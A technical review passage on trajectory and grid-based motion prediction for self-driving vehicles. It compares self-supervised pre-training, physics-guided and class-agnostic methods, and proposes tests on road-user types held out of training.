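Adding a class with OMEN takes less time than starting again. In the usual method, developers must label the new class in all the old recordings, label the old classes in the new ones, and retrain on everything. In a three-step nuScenes test on eight graphics processors, repeating this joint training took almost 20 hours, while OMEN took 12.5. These times exclude human labelling, where OMEN probably saves more.

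The 300 sequences are still a lot for a rare type. At 20 seconds each, they total 100 minutes of driving in which the type appears. If mobility scooters appeared in one sequence out of every thousand, collecting 300 examples would require about 1,700 hours of recording. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving ten hours a day could do that in two days, but a small test fleet might need months. Somebody would also have to find the scooters in the recordings, and a detector that hasn't been trained to recognise them would be little help.

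A motion-based labelling process like Waymo's could collect every moving object that matches no known class, and people could then decide which ones should get their own class. The predictor could train on the unnamed tracks in the meantime. Neither Najibi and colleagues nor Schischka and colleagues tested this combination, and its value would depend on finding more than half of the moving objects.

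The period before a type is added matters most for safety, and OMEN's planning tests illustrate what can happen during it. After the first step, when the system had learned only cars, its planned path led to a collision in 0.25% of cases on average, compared with 0.16% after it had learned all seven classes. The exact difference means little, because the plans were tested against recorded traffic that could not react to them and the rate rose and fell between steps. The problem is clearer in individual scenes where the system had learned only cars. It planned to brake too late at one pedestrian crossing and did not plan to give way at all at another.

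Motion-based labels would shorten this period but not remove it. When a new type of road user first appears, there are no recordings of it to label, so the forecast depends entirely on what the predictor has learned from other road users.

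## Pre-training on unlabelled motion

Self-supervised pre-training is meant to make what a predictor learns from familiar road users more general. The predictor first trains on an artificial task whose answers are already in the data, such as filling in a hidden part of a track. It then trains on forecasting, a stage called fine-tuning.

"Unlabelled" is slightly misleading, because the artificial task needs no class names but usually needs tracks. Cheng, Mei and Liu (2023) point out in *Forecast-MAE* that a language model can pre-train on raw text, while a predictor needs annotated tracks and hand-made maps. If nobody drew a box around a horse, it is therefore missing from pre-training too. Predicting raw sensor data avoids this problem, but Wang and colleagues note that it takes far more computing and often provides no explicit information about separate objects.

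### Filling in hidden parts of a track

*Self-supervised Pretraining for Integrated Prediction and Planning of Automated Vehicles* (2025) uses one simple method, which hides a random half of each track's frames. For a cyclist who rides along a street and turns a corner, for example, the network might receive three of six positions (in metres).

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
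| True position | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (6, 0) | (9, 0) | (11, 2) | (12, 5) |
| Input | (0, 0) | hidden | (6, 0) | hidden | hidden | (12, 5) |
| Straight-line guess | | (3, 0) | | (8, 1.7) | (10, 3.3) | |
| Error (m) | | 0 | | 1.9 | 1.7 | |

Joining the visible points with straight lines gives an average error of 1.2 m. Training adjusts the network to reduce its error, without using the label "cyclist". To do better than straight lines, the network has to learn that riders keep going until the corner and then turn, and it can use the map to find the corner.

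Hiding the last three positions instead makes the task ordinary forecasting. A guess that the cyclist continues straight at 3 m/s would then miss the final position by 5.8 m.

Forecast-MAE hides either the whole history or the whole future of each road user, and about half of the lane segments. An encoder turns the visible pieces into lists of numbers, from which a decoder reconstructs the hidden pieces. For fine-tuning, Cheng and colleagues replace this decoder with a new one that outputs six possible paths. The survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* identifies Traj-MAE as the first method of this kind. Traj-MAE trained separate encoders for tracks and maps, and so put little emphasis on how the two relate.

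A badly chosen pre-training task can make the predictor worse. When the network received every road user's future and had to reconstruct only histories, its minADE after fine-tuning was 0.864 m, compared with 0.831 m without pre-training. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the network took a shortcut by extrapolating backwards from the future. Hiding some futures as well removed the shortcut and reduced minADE to 0.814 m.

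### Matching two views of the same scene

Pre-training can also teach a network to recognise that two partial views belong together. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *SmartPretrain*, cut two non-overlapping time windows from one recording. The network turns road user $i$'s motion in one window into a list of numbers $z_i$, and a slowly updated copy of the network turns its motion in the other window into $z'_i$. With $r$ as the similarity of two lists and $\tau$ as a scaling constant, training minimises

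$$-\log\frac{e^{r(z_i,z'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j\neq i}e^{r(z_i,z_j)/\tau}+\sum_{j}e^{r(z_i,z'_j)/\tau}}$$

This value falls when the two lists for the same road user become more like each other or less like the lists for other road users. This is called contrastive training. SmartPretrain combines it with a reconstruction task, in which the network uses one window to work out the track in the other.

The contrastive task may teach the network something about road-user type even without class labels. The network can match a road user's two windows by whatever stays the same between them, including a typical speed or way of turning. But the formula also pushes apart the representations of two pedestrians who walk in the same way, so it doesn't directly reward grouping by type.

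*Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning and Adaptive Prompting* (Messaoud, Cord and Alahi, 2025) presents PerReg+, a predictor that uses two networks during training. The "teacher" receives the whole scene, including the future, while the "student" receives a version with 90% of past time steps, 97% of future time steps and 75% of map points hidden. Both assign the scene to learned clusters, and the student is trained to match the teacher's cluster probabilities. The student is also trained to reconstruct complete tracks and lanes and to forecast motion.

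For fine-tuning, Messaoud and colleagues keep the decoder and freeze most of the network. They train only a set of prompts and the part of the network that outputs the paths. The prompts are extra input vectors chosen according to the scene's cluster. These clusters contain whole scenes, unlike the learned motion groups discussed earlier, which contain individual road users.

*DECAMP* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of masking. An encoder trained together with a decoder may learn features that suit reconstruction better than forecasting. DECAMP puts a third part, the regressor, between them. The regressor uses the visible pieces to predict the numbers that the encoder would produce for the hidden pieces. From this prediction alone, the decoder reconstructs speeds as well as positions. The best results came from hiding 30% of the history, 70% of the future and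 50% of the map.

### How much pre-training helped

The table compares predictors with and without pre-training. Messaoud and colleagues emphasise Brier-minFDE, which adds a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ to minFDE. Here $p$ is the confidence that the predictor assigned to its best path. DECAMP's figures are for joint forecasts of several road users, so its errors are not directly comparable with those of the other methods.

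| Method | Test | Metric | Without | With | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-MAE | Argoverse 2 | minFDE | 1.436 | 1.409 | 1.9% |
| Forecast-MAE | three Argoverse 2 cities, tested in three others | minFDE | 1.645 | 1.613 | 1.9% |
| SmartPretrain, with Forecast-MAE's network | Argoverse 2 | minFDE | 1.436 | 1.372 | 4.5% |
| SmartPretrain, with the predictor QCNet | Argoverse 2, after pre-training on three datasets | minFDE | 1.253 | 1.191 | 4.9% |
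| DECAMP | Argoverse 2 | average minFDE | 1.668 | 1.534 | 8.0% |
| PerReg+ | nuScenes | Brier-minFDE | 3.06 | 2.62 | 14.4% |
| PerReg+ | Waymo | Brier-minFDE | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.4% |
| PerReg+ | trained on Waymo, tested on nuScenes | Brier-minFDE | 3.12 | 2.75 | 11.8% |

Pre-training helped in every row. Longer training doesn't explain Forecast-MAE's gain, because the version without pre-training did not improve when Cheng and colleagues trained it for up to 80 passes through the data instead of 60. But Forecast-MAE's minFDE fell by the same 1.9% in familiar and unfamiliar cities, so there is little sign that masking helped more in new places.

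Messaoud and colleagues also report a 6.8% lower error "on smaller datasets". This matches the gap in Brier-minFDE on nuScenes, where PerReg+ scored 2.62 and a pre-trained Forecast-MAE scored 2.81. Both methods were pre-trained, so the gap does not measure the effect of pre-training. On Argoverse 2, PerReg+ had no advantage, scoring 2.07 to Forecast-MAE's 2.05.

Pre-training affected PerReg+ much less on Waymo, which supplied 1.8 million training examples, than on nuScenes, which supplied 32,000. It also mattered less when the training data combined the test dataset with others. After training on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo together, PerReg+ scored 2.32 on nuScenes without pre-training and 2.28 with it. Pre-training seems to make up partly for missing data, so there is reason to hope it would help with unseen types of road user.

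Masked reconstruction contributed little to PerReg+. When Messaoud and colleagues added components one at a time on nuScenes, reconstruction reduced the error only from 3.06 to 3.02. Forecasting during pre-training and matching the teacher brought most of the improvement. In DECAMP, reconstructing speeds helped more than reconstructing positions. With the regressor, average minFDE was 1.551 m for speeds alone and 1.592 m for positions alone.

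#### Results on new datasets

The 11.8% reduction is the strongest result for transfer to a new dataset. PerReg+ was trained and fine-tuned only on Waymo, then tested on nuScenes without further training. The final error of the best predicted path fell from 2.51 to 2.07 m. In the same test, Forecast-MAE's pre-training reduced Brier-minFDE only from 3.30 to 3.28, so the gain depends on the pre-training method.

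Training on the new dataset still made a larger difference. When Messaoud and colleagues pre-trained PerReg+ on Waymo and then fine-tuned the whole network on nuScenes, Brier-minFDE fell to 2.27. Such fine-tuning is impossible for a road user that has never been recorded.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether pre-training on one dataset helps a predictor that is later fine-tuned on another. They pre-trained the predictor HiVT on Argoverse 2 with SmartPretrain's tasks and fine-tuned it on Argoverse 1, which reduced minFDE from 0.969 m without pre-training to 0.951 m. Pre-training on Argoverse 1 instead reduced it to 0.940 m. When they replaced SmartPretrain's tasks with ordinary forecasting on Argoverse 2, minFDE rose above the baseline to about 1.08 m.

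This suggests that a model learns something more transferable from the artificial tasks than from forecasting, but the evidence is mixed. Training HiVT on both datasets at once also made it worse, whereas Messaoud and colleagues found that combining datasets helped most of the predictors they tested. They used software that converts all the datasets to a common format, so differences in data preparation may explain part of the disagreement.

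### Where class labels remain

| Method | Class label in the input | Road users forecast in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast-MAE | yes | the five moving classes in Argoverse 2 |
| SmartPretrain | depends on the predictor; yes with Forecast-MAE's network | vehicles in Argoverse 1, the five classes in Argoverse 2 |
| PerReg+ | not among the listed inputs | vehicles only |
| DECAMP | not among the listed inputs | the five classes in Argoverse 2 |

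Forecast-MAE adds a learned code for each road user's category to the encoded track. Its training is self-supervised because the reconstruction targets are positions, but the predictor still uses the category as an input. SmartPretrain works with existing predictors and keeps any class labels they use.

PerReg+ depends on class less visibly. Its listed inputs for each road user are features such as position, velocity and acceleration, but Messaoud and colleagues limited the training and validation examples to vehicles. The 6.8% and 11.8% figures therefore apply only to vehicles, the latter in a new dataset.

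SmartPretrain also pre-trains only on complete tracks. This makes the data more consistent, but if trackers lose unfamiliar road users more often, it removes many of the examples that could broaden what the network learns.

Class labels can also complicate a test on a new dataset. *MoCAR* (2026) trains a predictor on Argoverse 2 and tests it on Argoverse 1, which has different categories. It labels the recording vehicle and the vehicle chosen for forecasting as "vehicle", and everyone else as "other/unknown". Pedestrians, who have a class in Argoverse 2, are therefore labelled "other/unknown" in the test, even though the predictor was trained on them.

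None of these experiments removed a type of road user from training and then measured the forecasts for that type. They showed gains on new cities and datasets, but they provide no direct evidence that pre-training improves forecasts for unseen types.

Pre-training could still be useful for types of road user that are recorded but unnamed. Masking needs only positions, so a predictor could pre-train on the tracks that Waymo's motion-based process produced for moving objects of any kind. Fine-tuning would have to include those tracks too, or the predictor might lose some of what it had learned about them. None of the four studies tried this.

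### Building in the way vehicles move

Instead of learning general features of motion from data, a predictor can start with a rule that holds everywhere. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*. They use the bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. It adds steering and acceleration to the unicycle model described earlier, in which a vehicle moves the way it points. For steering angle $\delta$, wheelbase $L$ and acceleration $a$, the heading $\theta$ and speed $v$ change at the rates

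$$ \dot\theta=\frac{v\tan\delta}{L},\qquad \dot v=a$$

A network estimates the turning rate $\dot\theta$ and the acceleration, and the equations convert them into rough paths. Further layers adjust these paths using the map and the other road users.

The predictor is also designed to ignore map features specific to one city. During training, it replaces half of the encoded map features with random numbers and learns to give nearly the same forecast as before. This encourages it to encode the information it needs in the other half.

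Zong and colleagues trained on nuPlan recordings from Pittsburgh and tested on nuScenes recordings from Boston and Singapore. Their model's minFDE was 2.21 m, 16% lower than the 2.62 m of Wayformer, the best competing predictor. When they trained on a tenth of the Waymo data and tested on nuPlan, the advantage was only 4% (1.95 m against 2.03 m).

Forecast-MAE and another masking method, RMP, did worse than Wayformer in both tests. Zong and colleagues argue that masking within one dataset does not guarantee transferable features. The networks differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking. It is consistent, though, with the tiny gain Messaoud and colleagues found for Forecast-MAE.

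Removing the physical equations raised minFDE from 2.01 to 2.53 m in the nuPlan-to-nuScenes test. The complete model averaged 2.21 m over three runs in the main experiment, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The equations plausibly still help, because a car steers the same way in Boston as in Pittsburgh.

However, the model forecasts only the recording vehicle, so the experiments provide no evidence about other types of road user, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Zong and colleagues also acknowledge that the bicycle model is a simplification even for real vehicles.

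The rule would be wrong for some road users. A car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m and a maximum steering angle of 35° has a turning radius of $2.8/\tan 35^\circ\approx4$ m. Suppose a powered wheelchair is moving along the kerb at 1.5 m/s, turns on the spot and heads across the road. Ignoring the time it takes to turn, it is 2 m into the road after 1.3 seconds. Under a strict bicycle model with the car's limits, the wheelchair would take 2.8 seconds to get that far across and would end up about 3.5 m further along the road.

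Zong and colleagues' predictor is less strict than this. Its network estimates the turning rate directly, so the wheelbase doesn't limit it, and the later layers can change the path. The equations still tie motion to heading, which fails for a horse stepping sideways, as it did for the towed pickup in Phoenix. The later layers could learn to correct such errors, but only from examples of that kind of motion.

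The same rule could help with an unseen type of road user that steers like a car. A mobility scooter has a shorter wheelbase and lower speed, but it can't slide sideways either. But a designer would have to decide which road users the rule applies to, and using class labels to do so would bring back the risk of a wrong label.

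## Predicting motion on a grid without detecting objects

Most of the methods described so far need a box around a road user before they can forecast its motion. Grid methods instead divide the ground around the vehicle into small squares and forecast how far the contents of each occupied square will move. A mobility scooter gets a forecast even if no detector recognises it, because laser pulses bounced off it.

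### From laser scans to moving cells

*MotionNet* (Wu, Chen and Metaxas, 2020) set the pattern for most later work. Its network takes the current lidar scan and four earlier ones, 0.2 seconds apart. It first aligns the earlier scans to the vehicle's current position, so that a wall stays in one place and only moving things shift. Without this step, the error for fast-moving cells was 61% higher.

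The grid covers an area of 64 by 64 m centred on the vehicle, in cells 25 cm wide. Each cell is a stack of 13 layers, and each layer contains a 1 if at least one laser point fell inside it and a 0 otherwise. The five scans become five images of 256 by 256 pixels, like a short film. The network slides small filters across these images in space and time, and returns three things for each cell:

- a class (background, vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other)
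- the probability that the cell is static
- its displacement over the next second, in steps of 0.05 seconds

A scooter travelling at 3 m/s should move 15 cm in each step and 3 m, or 12 cells, in one second. The whole calculation takes 19 milliseconds.

Wu and colleagues expect this design to cope better with unseen types because each cell contains a small piece of shape that many types share, no step discards uncertain detections, and motion itself suggests that something is there. In their tests, MotionNet's mean error for fast cells was 0.95 m after one second, compared with 3.99 m for a detector followed by a simple tracker. They attribute most of that gap to unstable detections, so a better detector would narrow it.

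MotionNet still depends on class labels in two ways. It learns from human-drawn boxes and treats everything outside them as motionless, so a moving horse without a box is a misleading training example here too. It also sets the motion of any cell it classifies as background to zero, to stop walls from jittering. If it mistakes an unfamiliar road user for background, it therefore predicts no motion. A designer could leave this filter out with little loss of accuracy, since removing it along with a similar filter for static cells raised the static error only from 2.6 to 3.3 cm. Fixing the first problem requires training without boxes.

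### Learning from the next scan

A grid network can train on the next lidar scan instead of the future track positions that other predictors use. Luo, Yang and Yuille (2021) trained a network called PillarMotion this way, with no human labels, in *Self-Supervised Pillar Motion Learning for Autonomous Driving*. The network predicts a displacement for each grid cell. The training process then moves the cell's points by that amount, which should place them on the points of the next scan.

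The Chamfer distance measures how well they do. If $\hat S$ is the set of moved points and $S'$ the next scan, a common version is

$$L=\frac{1}{|\hat S|}\sum_{x\in\hat S}\min_{y\in S'}\lVert x-y\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{y\in S'}\min_{x\in\hat S}\lVert y-x\rVert^2$$

The method matches each moved point to its nearest neighbour in the next scan, and each point in the next scan to its nearest moved point, so nobody has to specify which points correspond.

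In this example, a laser scan has three points on a cyclist, at 0, 0.5 and 1 m along the road. Half a second later the cyclist has moved 2 m, and a second scan has points at 2, 2.5 and 3 m. The middle column of the table gives the Chamfer distance for four possible predictions. The last column gives the distances when a parked van hides the front point, at 3 m, in the second scan.

| Predicted displacement | All points visible | Front point hidden |
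|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 4.83 | 4.04 |
| 1.5 m | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 1.92 m | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 2 m (correct) | 0 | 0.08 |

When all points are visible, the correct answer gives the lowest value. When one point is hidden, 1.92 m gives a lower value than the correct answer, and 1.5 m gives the same value as the correct answer despite being half a metre off. The hidden point has no partner, so the formula pairs it with a neighbour, which shifts the forecast backwards.

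Wrong matches also occur without occlusion. As the vehicle drives past a hedge, the laser hits different leaves in each scan, and matching them produces motion where there is none. Fang, Liu and colleagues call this "fake flow" in *Self-Supervised Bird's Eye View Motion Prediction with Cross-Modality Signals* (2024). Matching can also miss the real motion of fast objects. A car at 15 m/s moves 7.5 m in half a second, so the nearest point in the next scan may belong to the car behind it.

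### Correcting the matches

Luo and colleagues used camera images as a check during training. They measured how each pixel moved between two images, subtracted the part caused by the vehicle's own motion, and penalised the network when its predicted motion disagreed with the remainder. They also used the images to estimate which points were static, and gave those points less weight. PillarMotion still had a mean error of 3.55 m for fast cells. This training was more useful as a starting point for supervised training. In the supplement, a network pre-trained this way and then fine-tuned on 20% of the labelled data had an error of 1.03 m for fast cells, compared with 2.09 m without pre-training.

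Fang and colleagues applied the Chamfer distance only to points identified as moving from the images, and gave static points a target of zero. They also required points on the same small patch of an object to move together. With that requirement in place, restricting the Chamfer distance to moving points cut the static error from 21 to 5 cm and the fast error from 3.19 to 2.08 m.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction with Spatial and Temporal Consistency Regularizations*, dropped the cameras and the Chamfer distance. Their method pairs all the occupied cells of two scans at once, at the lowest total cost, instead of letting each point choose its nearest neighbour. It then penalises three kinds of inconsistency:

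- different motion within one cluster of cells
- different speeds over shorter and longer forecasts
- a forecast that isn't the reverse of the one made from the recording played backwards

Together these penalties cut the fast error from 3.45 to 2.29 m. The clusters sometimes joined cells from different objects, as Waymo's motion-based boxes did.

*Motion Cues from Image-based Point Tracking for LiDAR Scene Flow Estimation* (2026) still applies the Chamfer distance to moving points, after separating them from static ones. *SelfOccFlow* (Timoneda, Herb and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation while learning three-dimensional occupancy and motion without human labels.

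### SelfMotion-NG and WeakMotion-NG

*Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* presents two methods that keep the Chamfer distance but make it less sensitive to wrong matches. Like Waymo's labelling process, both methods set aside the points near the ground (here, within 40 cm) and match only the rest. When SelfMotion-NG ("NG" stands for "non-ground") learned from all the points instead, its fast error rose from 2.18 m to 6.12 m.

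The methods then match the current scan with two others, from half a second earlier and half a second later. Let $y_f$ be the displacement from a point to its match in the later scan, and $y_b$ the displacement to its match in the earlier one. If the object moves steadily, these are equal and opposite. The point's weight in training is

$$w=e^{-\lVert y_f+y_b\rVert^2}$$

For a cyclist who moves 2 m in each half-second, the forward and backward displacements sum to zero and the weight is 1. If a wrong match makes the backward displacement only 0.5 m, the weight falls to about 0.1. The methods also replace the squared distance $\epsilon^2$ in the Chamfer formula with $\epsilon^2/(\epsilon^2+1)$, which never exceeds 1. A match with a 10 m error then contributes 0.99 instead of 100 and can no longer dominate the training. A final term encourages neighbouring points to move alike.

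Some of these choices could make predictions worse for unfamiliar road users. If all the points on a small dog lie within 40 cm of the ground, training pushes its predicted motion towards zero. A larger dog that stands still and then runs 2 m in the next half-second gets a weight of only 0.02 because its motion looks like a wrong match, so the network would learn mainly from steady movement.

SelfMotion-NG uses no human labels. WeakMotion-NG adds a second output that separates foreground from background, and sets the motion of background cells to zero. This output needs human labels for about 0.01% of the points in nuScenes and 0.001% in Waymo. The table gives mean errors in metres after one second, and "slow" means up to 5 m/s.

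| Method | Human labels for training | nuScenes: static | slow | fast | Waymo: static | slow | fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing moves | none | 0 | 0.61 | 8.65 | – | – | – |
| PillarMotion | none | 0.162 | 0.70 | 3.55 | – | – | – |
| Fang and colleagues | none | 0.051 | 0.42 | 2.08 | – | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | none | 0.042 | 0.32 | 2.29 | 0.052 | 0.44 | 2.37 |
| SelfMotion-NG | none | 0.044 | 0.27 | 2.18 | 0.042 | 0.34 | 1.81 |
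| WeakMotion-NG | foreground, a few points | 0.037 | 0.25 | 1.64 | 0.040 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| MotionNet | boxes and tracks | 0.020 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.026 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

For slow cells on nuScenes, SelfMotion-NG's error is within 16% of that under full supervision, and WeakMotion-NG's is within 8%. The gap is much wider for fast cells, where SelfMotion-NG's error is 2.3 times MotionNet's and WeakMotion-NG's is 1.7 times. Labelling more of the foreground helped only up to a point. A related method from the same work had an error for fast cells of 1.21 m with 1% of the points labelled and 1.20 m with all of them labelled.

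The slow result is the more relevant one for wheelchairs and mobility scooters, but good scores in this group come partly from cells that barely move. Assuming that nothing moves gives a median error of 9.7 cm for slow cells, so half of them moved less than 10 cm in the second. SelfMotion-NG's median error is only slightly lower, at 9.4 cm. The scores therefore provide limited evidence about predictions for a wheelchair user travelling at 1.5 m/s.

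These two methods predict only half a second of motion and double it to reach one second, which adds another error. *Joint Perception and Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a survey, describes such extrapolation as reasonable because objects usually move steadily over short periods. But if a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 7 m/s², doubling even a perfect half-second forecast puts it 1.75 m too far ahead after one second.

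WeakMotion-NG's foreground labels also reintroduce a list of classes, because nuScenes defines "foreground" as 23 named classes. The network recognised only 76% of foreground cells and would set the motion of the rest to zero. Errors for moving cells fell overall, so most of the missed cells were probably stationary. However, a type of road user that looks unlike any of the 23 classes is more likely to be missed.

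### PriorMotion

MotionNet can also predict different motions for the front and back of one lorry, especially far away, where laser points are sparse, because it forecasts each cell more or less separately. *PriorMotion* (Qian, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem, but it is fully supervised and uses class labels in training, so it doesn't reduce the need for human annotation.

During training, an extra part of the network receives the true future motion, both as a complete grid and as a list of objects with their classes and displacements. From these it learns a compressed description of realistic motion, for example that all the cells of a car move together. The main network receives only the laser scans and learns to predict a probability distribution that matches this description. In the vehicle, the main network runs without the extra part, drawing a sample from its distribution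 and unrolling it into 20 steps of motion.

With MotionNet's encoder, PriorMotion had errors of 0.025 m for static cells, 0.22 m for slow cells and 0.83 m for fast cells. Qian and colleagues report a 16% reduction for fast cells compared with a version of MotionNet whose error was 0.99 m. The advantage almost disappears against another MotionNet in their results, which was trained with data augmentation (altered copies of the training scenes) and had a fast-cell error of 0.84 m. PriorMotion did not use augmentation and might also improve with it, but the comparison provides little evidence that its more complex design was needed to reach this level of average accuracy.

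The results are stronger beyond 20 m, where the fast error fell from 1.30 to 0.85 m and motion within one object varied much less. PriorMotion takes 69 milliseconds per forecast, within the 100-millisecond limit that Qian and colleagues set for real-time use.

### What a grid forecast leaves out

The forecasts cover one second, compared with six or eight in the trajectory benchmarks. These grids extend only 32 m from the vehicle, so in the Uber crash the woman would have come within range only about 1.6 seconds before impact, too late for the SUV to stop within Uber's braking limits. The grid could be larger, but nuScenes has few laser points on distant objects.

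A cell also has no lasting identity. One advantage is that there is no track to lose when an object's label changes. But the network's input covers less than a second of the past, so it cannot use the fact that a child walked behind a van three seconds ago. It also cannot connect a cyclist's earlier glance or slowing with a later turn.

Most grid methods predict a single displacement for each cell, without a destination. When several futures are possible, training can favour a displacement somewhere between them. PriorMotion could draw several samples, but its output is scored mainly as a single forecast. Possible futures have little time to diverge over one second, so relying on a single forecast matters more if a planner extends it further.

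Grid-based methods also model interactions between road users poorly, for a similar reason. A network that processes cells can learn that motion near a junction differs from motion on an open road, but it does not explicitly represent one driver giving way to another. PriorMotion's list of objects is one attempt to add such a representation during training. *LEGO-Motion* (2025) instead adds object-level features to the grid, on the grounds that object-based and grid-based methods have complementary strengths.

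### Using the grid beside object forecasts

These weaknesses matter less if the grid is a second source of predictions. Wu and colleagues propose MotionNet as a backup to the box-based system, and Wang and colleagues propose the same role for their method. *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2026) is a more recent attempt to combine the two kinds of forecast.

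A planner could start with the object forecasts, which extend further ahead in time and include alternative motions. It would then move every occupied cell along its predicted displacement and mark where it lands at each time step. Cells inside a tracked object's box already have an object forecast, and any other moving cells belong to something the detector missed. Suppose an undetected mobility scooter is 2 m from the vehicle's planned path and approaching it at 3 m/s. Its cells reach the path after about 0.7 seconds, and the planner can slow the vehicle without identifying the scooter.

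The two sources can also conflict about the same object. If the object forecast predicts that a pedestrian will stand still, but the grid cells inside the pedestrian's box show sideways motion at 1.4 m/s, that is a reason to plan for both possibilities. Whether such a conflict should trigger emergency braking is a separate decision.

False motion limits how much a planner can rely on the grid. SelfMotion-NG's mean error for static cells is 4.4 cm and its median is zero. These figures would fit a network that correctly predicts no motion for 99 static cells in 100 but moves the other by more than 4 m. A scene with a thousand occupied static cells would then contain ten false movers, and braking for each would make the vehicle unusable. The planner could react only when several neighbouring cells show motion over several scans, but this delays its response and may filter out a small dog. The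 published tests measure displacement errors without a planner, so they don't show how to balance false braking against late or missed responses. If both sources depend on the same lidar, an object that returns no laser points will be missing from both.

### Results for types absent from training

Most of these papers report results by speed and give no separate score for types of road user absent from training. Wu and colleagues picture a plausible forecast for a person in a wheelchair, a type MotionNet had not seen in training. Luo and colleagues show a wheelchair and a dog. An object detector had not been trained on either type, but PillarMotion learned from raw scans, which may have included some. These few successful examples show that such forecasts are possible, but they don't measure how often the forecasts are right.

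A correct forecast can even lower an ordinary test score, as happened with the stroller in Waymo's labelling test. MotionNet's test data also have motion set to zero outside the human-drawn boxes, so correctly predicting that an unboxed horse will walk counts as an error.

PriorMotion comes closest to testing a model on a type of object held out of training. Qian and colleagues excluded all cells in the "other" class from the training loss, then measured the model's error on those cells.

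| Network | Slow cells: normal → "other" ignored | Fast cells: normal → "other" ignored |
|---|---|---|
| MotionNet | 0.070 → 0.093 (+32%) | 0.258 → 0.316 (+22%) |
| PriorMotion, MotionNet's encoder | 0.067 → 0.067 (−1%) | 0.197 → 0.228 (+16%) |
| BE-STI, another grid network | 0.074 → 0.074 (+1%) | 0.208 → 0.246 (+19%) |
| PriorMotion, BE-STI's encoder | 0.062 → 0.064 (+4%) | 0.167 → 0.196 (+17%) |

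These errors are on a different scale from the one-second errors above, so the percentages are more useful than the raw values. Qian and colleagues summarise the test with a "generalization" score of 81.6% for MotionNet and 86.4% for PriorMotion. Each score is the normal error for fast cells divided by the error when training ignored "other", although their printed formula inverts this ratio.

The increases are modest, which is encouraging for grid methods in general. PriorMotion's contribution is less clear, since it reduced them a lot with MotionNet's encoder but hardly at all with BE-STI's. Qian and colleagues state that object-based methods give almost random results under such masking, but their table compares only grid methods.

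The "other" class makes this an easy test. It contains every nuScenes object that isn't a car, bus, pedestrian or bicycle, so it includes lorries and trailers, which move much like the cars and buses kept in the training data. As in other pooled scores, wheelchairs are too rare to affect the result much.

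## Testing a predictor on types it has never seen

A held-out-type test removes one type of road user from training and then scores the predictor on that type. It is the most direct test of how a predictor would handle a road user missing from its training data, such as a mobility scooter or a horse, but very few researchers have run one. Waymo ran a similar experiment with a withheld category, but it combined all road users into one score. Most other tests of unfamiliar conditions change the city or the traffic situation and keep the same types of road user.

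### Removing the type from training

The held-out type should move differently from the types in the training data and have enough recorded tracks to give a usable score. Holding out buses would be a weak test, because lorries move in much the same way and would stay in the training data. Wheelchair users are a better choice, since a powered wheelchair can turn on the spot. The test should hold out several types in turn, because a predictor may do well on one that moves like a familiar type.

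Deleting the wheelchair users' tracks from the final training set is not enough. Their motion can still reach the predictor through:

- pre-training, which may use every track in the dataset
- the surroundings of other road users, such as a pedestrian walking beside a wheelchair
- learned groups or anchor paths that a designer calculated before removing the type
- the validation data that guide the choice of settings
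- the detector and tracker, or an image model trained on pictures from the web

Some wheelchair users may also be in the data under another class label. The Waymo motion data have only three classes, so someone would have to search the recordings to be sure that no wheelchair users were left.

Deleting the boxes around wheelchair users but keeping the recordings would train the detector to treat these people as background. Schischka and colleagues faced this problem with unlabelled classes. Leaving out every scene that contains the held-out type avoids it.

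Removing the scenes with wheelchair users also removes the ordinary road users in them. A comparison model that trains on all types should therefore use the same number of scenes, with the wheelchair scenes replacing similar ones. Otherwise it may do better only because it had more data about crossings and pavements.

A class-conditioned predictor needs some label for a wheelchair user during the test. The realistic choice is the one the vehicle's own perception system assigns. Repeating the test with every available label shows how much the results depend on the label.

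### Comparing with a straight line

An average error of 2 m for wheelchair users could be a failure or the best that any predictor can do. Two comparisons on the same tracks help to tell which. One is a constant-velocity forecast, which extends the road user's current motion in a straight line:

$$\hat y_t=x_0+v_0t$$

Here $x_0$ is the current position and $v_0$ the current velocity. This forecast involves no training, so no type is more unfamiliar to it than another. The other comparison is the same predictor trained on all types. If $E$ is the error of each, the share of the possible benefit that survives without training on the type is

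$$g=\frac{E_{\text{constant velocity}}-E_{\text{held out}}}{E_{\text{constant velocity}}-E_{\text{all types}}}$$

A value of 1 means that leaving the type out of training did not reduce accuracy. A value of 0 means that the predictor is no more accurate than a straight-line prediction, and a negative value means that it is less accurate.

Negative values of $g$ can occur even for ordinary cars. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, trained the transformer predictor MTR on vehicles from Waymo and tested it on vehicles from Argoverse 1. Its minADE was 6.85 m, compared with 3.27 m for constant velocity and 0.41 m for MTR trained on Argoverse 1. Applying the same formula to datasets instead of types gives $g\approx-1.3$. When MTR was trained on Argoverse 1 and tested on Waymo, its error was 5.03 m, compared with 6.57 m for constant velocity and 0.75 m for MTR trained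 on Waymo, so $g\approx0.26$.

An error 17 times as high for the same type of road user is surprising, and differences in how the datasets were prepared may explain part of it. Zong and colleagues found MTR's forecasts promising when they moved it between other datasets. A single cross-dataset result can therefore depend as much on how the data was converted as on the predictor.

The straight-line forecast should also get as many attempts as the predictor, since minADE and minFDE count only the best one.

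### Separating type from speed and difficulty

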